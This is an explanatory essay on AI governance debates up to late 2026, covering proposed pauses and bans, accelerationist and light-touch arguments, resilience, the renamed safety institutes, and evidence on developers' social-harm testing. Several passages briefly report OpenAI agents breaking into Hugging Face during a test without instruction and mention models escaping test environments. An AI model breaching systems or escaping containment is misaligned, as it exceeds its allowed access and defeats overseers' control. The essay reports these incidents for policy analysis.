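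In December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. A pause is easier to defend if it has a purpose and an end, such as passing a testing law. But Irreplaceable's halt would stop work on every frontier model, including those that no test had found dangerous.

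The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares trying to build superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because the companies themselves say it has a good chance of ending human life. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of death is about 17%, which is within Hinton's range. A player can refuse to play without knowing which chamber holds the bullet. But the comparison assumes that the danger is that large, which sceptics deny.

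Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence. In September, Sanders (2026) based his case in *Pause AI Development NOW* on the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Hugging Face incident. He and Representative Greg Casar then unveiled a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which models build better versions of themselves without human input.

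Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects to the bill's definition because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. Supporters could answer that lawmakers can narrow the definition, and that a vague boundary is no reason to permit everything beyond it. But a developer that faced punishment for building Heron would need to know in advance which abilities were illegal.

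An American ban would not bind China. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the AI security company Gladstone AI, doubt that the two countries will agree to a treaty. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris says that the Senate would have to ratify one and that nobody yet has the technology to check confidently whether China had stopped. He expects the two presidents to negotiate only after an AI incident kills people. Sanders argues that an AI beyond human control would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, which gives both governments a reason to cooperate, though neither could be sure the other was complying.

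Even a ban on AI capable of disempowering humanity would depend on testing. Before prosecutors could punish a company for building such a model, someone would have to measure what it could do, ideally before the company finished training it.

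## The case against strict testing and release limits

Opponents of strict AI rules disagree with one another, though people often call them all accelerationists. Accelerationists resist most restrictions. Light-touch reformers would accept government tests for a few grave dangers, but not a licence for every model. Resilience advocates expect dangerous abilities to spread within months whatever governments do, so they would focus on protecting hospitals, power grids and laboratories. If Heron turned out to be very good at hacking, an accelerationist would leave the decision about release to its developer, a reformer would want outside experts to check the developer's safeguards, and a resilience advocate would ask how soon hospitals could repair their software.

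### Lives and income lost to delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that only technology can keep economies growing and living standards rising, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He thinks AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls a death that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

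He makes a similar argument about income, citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces and the rest goes to everyone else. If Heron fitted that pattern, delaying it would cost the public about 50 times as much as it cost the developer. But Nordhaus's figure describes innovation in general, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular model does more good than harm. In September 2026 President Trump wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, and said that AI and data centres could become bigger drivers of development than oil and the internet.

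A reply to Andreessen in Fortune (2023) raised the questions of whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine and how he accounted for the lives that AI might end. Some people now do want something close to that slowdown, since Irreplaceable's proposed halt would cover the general-purpose models that medical researchers use. The second question is harder for him to answer. Drug regulators know that some patients die waiting for a good drug and others die from a bad one. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Anyone who counted only the deaths caused by delay would have urged her to move faster, but in other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

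The harm from delaying a release also depends on how long the delay lasts and who has to wait. Thirty days of testing does much less harm than a permanent ban, and under staged access a cancer laboratory could use Heron while the public waited.

### Rules that protect incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by supporting requirements that only a rich company can afford to meet. Vice President JD Vance made this a theme of his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He said the EU's data protection law, for example, burdens small firms with endless compliance costs, and that some block European users as a result.

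Rules can end up protecting large companies even when some of the people asking for them are sincere. *The Precautionary Empire*, from Andreessen's investment firm a16z, describes an alliance of "baptists and bootleggers" in AI, in which idealists campaign to protect the public while large companies quietly protect their market share. The phrase comes from American campaigns against alcohol, which sincere churchgoers supported and illegal sellers profited from. a16z has its own interest, because it invests in start-ups that would have to follow the rules.

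In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that damaged start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", although Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in it.

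The state laws are a poor example of capture. California's strictest requirements apply only to developers with very high revenues, so they burden companies like Anthropic but not most start-ups. The charge fits the federal review better, since only the companies that officials briefed know its rules. Licensing could also favour incumbents, even if it applied only above a certain level of capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended such a threshold in 2023, according to another article in Fortune (2023). A small company would then need no licence until it built something good enough to compete with OpenAI.

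On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Trump called the warnings a "hoax". He also asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks said again that Amodei's proposal looked like regulatory capture. These accusations are nearly opposite, since companies can hardly be seeking rules to make money if those rules would bankrupt them.

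Sacks made a better point when he told the executives that if the unreleased models are frightening, they should "go ahead" and slow down, but "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he also said they would face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Heron's developer could hold Heron back without a new law. But it might then lose its customers to a competitor that skipped the tests, and Amodei argued that voluntary action by one company would not be enough.

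Large companies don't all want the same thing either. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have both played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so its opposition is at least as self-interested as Anthropic's support. Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on who has to obey it and what it costs them.

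### The race with China

In June 2023 Andreessen wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China comes to dominate it. He argued that China sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that vision around the world (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Trump has similarly said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he told an audience in September 2026 that there would be no "second place" (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, The Korea Times, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session.

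The United States could lose its lead if it halted development for a long time and China didn't. A 30-day review is different because Heron's developer can train its next model while officials examine the current one. Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot". If he is right, a month of tests would threaten that lead less than it would in a close race. Chinese companies also have to wait for official approval before they launch a public chatbot.

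The race with China is also a poor reason to resist rules on present harms. For example, China gains no advantage if American photo-editing apps block requests for fake nude images of schoolgirls.

### Whether existing law is enough

Andreessen accepts that AI "will make it easier for bad people to do bad things", in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023). But AI is "math and code", he writes, so governments can't lock it up like plutonium. He thinks they can rely on criminal law instead. In a passage quoted in *Why AI may not save the world*, he argues that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a biological weapon are already crimes. In his view, the police should prevent these crimes where possible and prosecute the rest, and legislators can ban new misuses as they appear.

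Andreessen added that he didn't know of any proposed bad use of AI that was still legal. Less than two years later, Congress passed the Take It Down Act because federal law did not make it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult. Andreessen could reply that the law should work this way, banning a misuse once it is discovered. But the ban came too late for the people already depicted, and a pandemic might leave few offenders or prosecutors alive.

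A government might want both laws that punish harm afterward and laws that require proof of safety beforehand, as in aviation. Courts can punish a manufacturer after a crash, but regulators still make it prove that a new design is safe before the aircraft carries passengers. Criminal law also works badly when nobody intended the crime. Prosecutors can't charge a model, and nobody had instructed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to do so.

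Trump says the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He also claims to have stopped people in the industry from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to MeriTalk. Stopping something potentially bad means acting before it causes harm, as pre-release testing is meant to do. Trump called off an order in May 2026, but in June he signed a similar one that set up a federal review of models. That month the government also took two of Anthropic's products off the market. In September he signed the accord that provides for outside auditors on the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

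These measures amount to a concession that someone should examine powerful models before the public gets them. Accelerationists can still argue that Trump has not accepted a general duty to test, because the review is voluntary and limited to national security. That description fits the review but not the export controls on Anthropic.

### Accelerationists and present harms

Sacks shares the AI Now Institute's suspicion of talk about extinction, but he does not share its wish for more rules. Andreessen's manifesto lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility", along with "existential risk", as parts of a long campaign to demoralise society. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) contrasted his praise of technology with a decade in which many people had blamed the industry for inequality and misinformation.

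Vance told the Paris summit that protecting a child from an online predator is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that officials call misinformation. He also attacked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would be free of "ideological bias". A civil rights lawyer might agree with him about children but worry that a hiring tool that rejects women would be harder to correct if officials treated the correction as ideology. Vance did not dismiss safety entirely. He said that concerns about it don't all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

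### Dean Ball's light touch

Some people who worked for the Trump administration reject both strict licensing and Andreessen's approach. One is Dean Ball, who helped draft its 2025 AI Action Plan and is now at the Foundation for American Innovation. He wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. He thinks models like Mythos are both weapons and ordinary business software, so they can't be treated as only one or the other.

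He argues that if the Pentagon nationalised the AI companies, it would lose the energy of private competition and perhaps the foreign nationals who make up as much as half of their research staff. Licensing on the model of the FDA would be less drastic, but he says AI poses too many kinds of risk for any single body to understand, and both the industry and its opponents would press that body to decide their way. He calls such a regime "too deep a concentration of power". But he also rejects laissez-faire. Light regulation helped America succeed with computers and the internet, he says, but "AI really is different", and a model that can attack banks and power plants needs more supervision.

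The objection about scope is serious. A drug company tests a drug for particular conditions, in defined doses, on people it can follow. People might use Heron to draft a will or to explain a virus, and a regulator could hardly run a trial for every use. But a licensing body wouldn't have to cover them all. It could refuse a licence only for help with pathogens or large cyberattacks, and leave hiring tools to an agency that knows employment law. Aviation authorities already divide their work this way, with separate approvals for aircraft, airlines and pilots.

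Narrowing the licence would not reduce political pressure. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied Trump against the May order, and people like them could lobby a licensing body permanently. Aircraft makers also pressure their regulators, yet few passengers would prefer to fly without any regulators. Testing is the bigger difficulty, because aviation authorities learn what to look for from past crashes, and AI testers have nothing like that record.

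Under Ball's own plan, the federal government would turn the California and New York laws into a national standard, so that every frontier developer discloses how it handles the most serious risks. It would also pay CAISI and other agencies to test models for national security dangers. A network of private organisations would verify what developers claim about their safeguards and security. He mentions Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples.

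Under this plan, Heron's developer would publish its assessment of the model's hacking skills, government specialists would run their own tests, and private experts would inspect the company to see whether its filters worked as described. No official could refuse permission to launch. Private inspectors would escape some of the political pressure that worries Ball, but they would face commercial pressure. If Heron's developer chooses and pays its own inspector, it may not rehire a strict one. Ball leaves open whether developers would have to let inspectors in.

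People who want action on present harms would like the outside inspections in Ball's plan but not its list of things to inspect. His examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that act on their own for long periods. They leave out discrimination and sexual deepfakes, although nothing in his plan would prevent Congress from adding them.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think most of this debate pays too much attention to the models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and propose resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. They also warn that drastic measures to control a future superintelligence could make things worse. They still expect this "normal" technology to transform the economy,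 but over decades, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability changes much.

That argument about speed doesn't apply to criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. An attacker can use Heron on the day it comes out, without reorganising an office first. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

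Narayanan and Kapoor object to what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to keep a dangerous ability scarce. It worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. Other developers know the main techniques, and open-weight models match the best closed ones within months. Holding back Heron would therefore keep the ability scarce for a few months at most. To make the restriction last, the government would have to control open-weight models too, then access to closed models over the internet, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

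Opponents of strict limits point to encryption software. In the 1990s the American government restricted its export and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because criminals might use it to hide their messages. Courts and later administrations undid most of these limits, and encryption now protects online banking. Opponents also cite hacking tools called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of strange inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, and defenders have used them to repair many systems.

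To build resilience, experts would do more to find security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids, using AI, and governments would pay people to report flaws. Companies that make DNA to order would screen their customers' requests more carefully, and officials would track dangerous materials, to guard against pathogens whether or not the attacker uses AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every restriction. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. When the June order was still a rumour, they put voluntary testing low on this scale and said it could give defenders time to prepare. They thought limits on access might help in the short run. They called Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and other companies used Mythos to repair important software, valuable but insufficient.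 The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would seem to rank much higher, because officials imposed them without a new law, on a developer rather than an attacker, over what the models might do.

The Hugging Face breach gives their argument some support, because it began inside a test at OpenAI, so restrictions on public release could not have stopped it. But resilience also depends on someone seeing new models early enough to prepare for them.

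The argument is weakest in relying on the government to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American officials have done little to build resilience, because it requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. If Congress won't pay for hospital security, refusing to restrict Heron leaves hospitals with neither kind of protection. Even a few months' delay can matter a great deal to a hospital halfway through repairing its software.

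*AI is not normal technology* criticises the label "normal". It argues that gradual early effects don't prove that a technology resembles earlier ones, and that strong defences are even more urgent if AI is abnormal. A government could accept that criticism and still adopt most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Resilience advocates are closer than accelerationists to people who want action on present harms. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that the "normal technology" argument doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A law against nudify apps is hardly extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, because the harm has already happened, the apps have almost no legitimate use, and a legislature can pass the ban through the ordinary process. The two groups are more likely to clash over a general-purpose open-weight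 model that can also make fake nudes from people's photographs. Narayanan and Kapoor would be reluctant to withhold such a model from everyone just because some people will abuse it.

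## Whether the two concerns compete or can share one policy

The distraction claim may be about the public, governments or developers. Readers of articles about extinction might care less about fake nudes and biased hiring software. Governments might shift their testing institutes' work from discrimination to weapons. A company like Heron's developer might assign people to virology who would otherwise have checked the photo editor. Each of these could be true without the others, and the evidence is much better for the first than for the other two.

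### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about the public directly. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They preregistered each study, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data.

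One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing quality would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

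The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

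One result from the May study points the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale (β = −0.42). However, Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and testing that many is likely to produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger June study found no such fall (β = 0.11, p = 0.45). There was also weak evidence in May that the same headlines made immediate harms seem more likely, but that effect did not appear in June either. Chance is therefore the most plausible explanation for both results, although the June study was not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and people rated more statements.

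The experiments can't show what happens to budgets, because survey respondents can give high ratings to both fraud and extinction without having to divide a fixed sum between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, which do force a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines is also much weaker exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants were members of the public rather than the officials and executives who decide what to test.

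The limited evidence on funding doesn't suggest that support for work on present harms collapsed. In August 2023, a few months after the well-known statement on extinction risk from AI, the Ford Foundation made new grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which both focus on present harms. Nobody knows whether they would have received more without the statement.

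### The renamed institutes

President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered both concerns. It required safety reports from developers and told agencies to deal with discrimination, fraud and threats to privacy. Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, cites the order to explain why he gave up the distraction argument. He thinks campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's efforts, even when they would not work together. President Trump's revocation of the order set back both groups.

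In 2025 the British and American governments both took the word "safety" out of the names of their testing institutes. Britain went first, on 14 February, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks". This gives people who make the distraction claim a clear example of a government ranking discrimination below weapons.

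But the same announcement gave the institute more work on some present harms. A new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government was therefore favouring crime and security over fairness, and its priorities included some near-term harms. The institute's remit still included the more speculative dangers. In a 24 February statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute has also studied how chatbots persuade people, which matters both for scams and for large-scale manipulation.

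It is unclear how much work on bias the institute gave up. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described what the institute did. Ministers have an interest in making a change sound small. But if these accounts are right, weapons testing did not displace work on discrimination in 2025, because the institute had never done much of it.

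Critics of the change were mostly worried about defence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that military uses of frontier AI carry serious risks of their own. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, saw a move from "safety" towards "national security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. This complaint differs from the distraction claim, because a government focused on foreign armies can neglect both discrimination and loss of control.

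The American change on 3 June fits that pattern better than the British one. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and directed it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits loss of control and also discrimination, which researchers can demonstrate more easily than almost any other AI harm. The statement also directed CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, which has little to do with any kind of safety.

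Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argues that the institute turned away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competition. The institute's list of tasks partly supports both views, since tests for weapons remained but the institute now had to serve American industry as well as examine it.

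Lutnick justified the change by complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, not by warning of extinction. Safety advocates did not ask for the change, and many of them lost out too. The institutes' remits are good evidence that governments give discrimination low priority, but the published reasons suggest that ministers' enthusiasm for growth, dislike of what they consider censorship and interest in national security mattered more than any fear of a machine takeover.

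### What developers test and report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of developers' own work on social harms. It scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly by outside researchers. Each was scored on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A zero meant the source reported nothing on a topic, and a three meant it gave enough detail to understand the test properly.

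Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by topic, so nearly every study they found had something to report, while a developer's report got a zero for every topic it skipped. Even so, developers' reporting was thin. Only about 8% of their reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders can't easily supply that information because they don't know whom a company employs or what it pays.

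Reporting on some topics also got worse. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely with its most recent release in the study. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, the highest since early 2023. That last quarter included only 11 models, so the rise may depend largely on which companies happened to release something.

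Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another said companies kept quiet about the environment because they didn't want to look bad. Others complained that good tests did not exist or that they had nobody to run them. One interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business measures, or "if regulation forces us." These are reasons to expect a company to neglect social harms even if it paid no attention to the risks from pathogens.

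The study cannot show whether tests for catastrophic risks displaced tests for bias, because it does not measure both. Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations that developers ran with UK AISI and with private groups such as METR and Apollo Research, because those dealt with subjects like biosecurity. The study also measured what companies published, which may differ from what they tested. Establishing displacement would require knowing how many hours a company spent on each kind of test, how that changed over time, and what the testers would have done otherwise.

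The scores for individual companies offer a rough check. If work on catastrophic risk crowded out work on bias, the companies that do the most on catastrophic risk should report the least on bias. In a sample of developers, OpenAI averaged 1.47 for bias and Anthropic 1.22, while Mistral, which has said much less about catastrophe, averaged 0.27. This is the opposite of what a simple version of the distraction claim would predict, but it doesn't prove that the two kinds of testing help each other, because OpenAI and Anthropic are also much richer.

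A better example for supporters of the claim is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which set out how the company would handle its models' most dangerous abilities. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared it with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue that sorts AI risks into 24 categories. Under the framework, OpenAI prioritised testing for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that can improve itself, which fell into only 3 of the 24 categories. The other 21 included discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy.

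Three out of 24 sounds worse than it is, because the number depends on how the catalogue groups harms. It puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in one category but splits discrimination and toxic content into three. OpenAI also tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias and fairness outside the framework, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge. But there was no specific guidance on what safeguards to apply for harms outside the framework, so a bad score on fairness was less likely to delay a release than a bad score on hacking.

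Including a danger on OpenAI's list did not guarantee much protection against it either. Coggins and colleagues point out that the chief executive could reject the safety advisers' recommendations or decide without them, subject to oversight by a board committee. A company can therefore neglect discrimination and still fail to take proper care over pathogens. The framework shows which dangers OpenAI thought most important, but it doesn't show that anyone moved from one kind of testing to the other.

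### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on why

The two concerns may still compete, but this evidence gives no good reason to assume that a gain for one is usually a loss for the other. In 2021, the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way for the two camps to cooperate. *Bridging the gap* borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people often agree on a practical decision even when they disagree about the theory behind it. For example, two judges may both think a search illegal, one because it violated a right and the other because such searches do more harm than good.

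In Heron's case, a civil rights lawyer and a virologist can both want outsiders to inspect the model before release. The lawyer expects the inspectors to find bias, and the virologist expects them to find dangerous advice on growing a virus. They can support the same law without agreeing on which danger is worse.

The lawyer and the virologist can share one policy as long as the law doesn't have to answer the question they disagree about. Both will support "inspection", but somebody has to write down what the inspectors look for and what result would delay the launch. In California's law, a duty to publish risk assessments could have served both of them, but legislators tied it to a definition of catastrophe that leaves out nearly all the lawyer's cases.

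In *Two types of AI existential risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a deeper reason for the camps to cooperate. Besides a decisive catastrophe that happens in a single event, she describes an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from AI interact and gradually weaken political and economic institutions. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

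Suppose cloned voices become so common that people stop believing what they hear on the phone, while hackers keep closing hospitals for a few days at a time. If a serious epidemic then begins, many people may ignore officials' warnings, and the hospitals may already be in trouble. Nobody would blame the resulting deaths on a particular model, but years of fraud and hacking would have made the epidemic much worse. On this account, protecting people from voice-cloning fraud also does a little to prevent catastrophe.

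Coggins and colleagues use Kasirzadeh's argument to criticise one of OpenAI's tests for deciding which risks to prioritise, that the harm should be "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm that builds up slowly can fail this test for years because at each stage it still looks fixable. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, which it had rated under its earlier framework, from its list of priorities. Persuasion plausibly does most of its damage gradually.

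The accumulative account is extremely hard to test. Many steps separate cloned voices from social collapse, and societies have survived a great deal of fraud and lying. Critics who call extinction by superintelligence speculative can hardly accept this alternative without asking for the same kind of evidence. The account also gives Heron's testers limited guidance, because any single model would add only a little to a process involving hundreds of products. It mainly supports monitoring society after release. People who campaign against sexual deepfakes may also reasonably object to the suggestion that a schoolgirl's humiliation matters more because it might eventually help bring down the state.

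### Sorting harms by urgency and consequence

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a practical attempt to cover both concerns. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from research groups in several countries. The report does not cover military AI.

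Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their colleagues sort situations by urgency and possible consequences. A situation is more urgent if the harm is already frequent, if it can spread quickly and if there is little time to intervene. Its possible consequences are greater if it could affect many people, last a long time or be hard to reverse. Their method has a different main response for each combination. The table shows how it applies to four things that could go wrong with Heron.

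| Harm | Urgency | Possible consequences | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users make sexual deepfakes with the photo editor | High, because users copy one another within hours | Severe for the victim, but each incident affects few people | Contain it quickly: take reports, remove images, switch the function off |
| A hiring tool built on Heron favours men | Lower, because the damage builds up over many decisions | Wide, if many employers buy the tool | Monitor results for different groups over time and adjust the tool |
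| Heron coaches a novice in growing a pathogen | High, because there may be no time to intervene afterwards | Very wide and hard to reverse | Test before release, then add safeguards, restrict or postpone |
| Heron gives the wrong opening hours for a shop | Low | Small and easy to correct | Routine checks and feedback from users |

This arrangement is better than arguing over which concern matters more, because it gives discrimination and pathogens each a suitable method. It also allows the level of scrutiny to change with the setting. If a hospital starts using the chatbot Heron, a mistake about a drug dose needs far more than the routine checks that suit a mistake about a shop's opening hours. The authors recommend a new assessment when a product enters such a setting, when many more people start using it or when similar incidents begin to cluster.

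For sexual deepfakes, however, the method gives poor advice if a company follows it literally. xAI contained the problem with Grok only after users had made an enormous number of pictures. Because that harm may be permanent, the method's own measure should rate its consequences as more serious. An inexpensive test before release is worth running even for a harm that affects one person at a time. Similarly, monitoring may improve a hiring tool for next year's applicants, but a woman it rejected this year still needs a way to complain.

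The method also does not consider probability separately. Help with pathogens counts as urgent because there would be so little time to stop an outbreak, although such help may never cause one. Two dangers with the same speed and consequences would get the same response even if one were a thousand times more likely. The authors set no numerical thresholds and describe their judgments as qualitative. They tell a company what kind of action to take on each harm, but Heron's developer would still have to decide how many of its twelve testers to assign to each.

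### Measures that serve both concerns

Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure for both camps to support. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident broadly enough to include physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of property and violation of people's rights. One office could therefore receive reports of both a new voice-cloning scam and a model that escaped its test environment. It would need different thresholds for investigating them. A single scam call isn't worth an investigation, but 10,000 similar calls are. One escaped model is serious even if it did no damage.

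Few countries have such a system. In a survey of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Researchers depend heavily on press coverage. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted about 2,700 incidents and hazards in media reports in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. The count for the first eight months of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025. Some of that growth may come from journalists paying more attention. Journalists also can't report what companies keep private, which likely includes most near misses.

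Britain plans a partial remedy. On 12 October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced changes to a cybersecurity bill on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Because the bill aims to protect organisations from cyberattacks and loss of control, it might not cover a scandal like Grok's. Parliament could include such cases by widening the definition of an incident, which would cost much less than building a second reporting system later.

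Audits can also serve both concerns if the auditor has enough access to the company. An auditor who can read Heron's test results, user complaints and internal messages can check whether the filters on virology work and whether managers ignored warnings about the photo editor. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors but names only cyber, biological and chemical threats. Adding sexual deepfakes and discrimination would require auditors with additional skills, though they could use the same right of access. Compulsory audits could meaningfully reduce social harms, since a developer told Reuel and colleagues that regulation is one reason evaluations happen, alongside sales and business measures.

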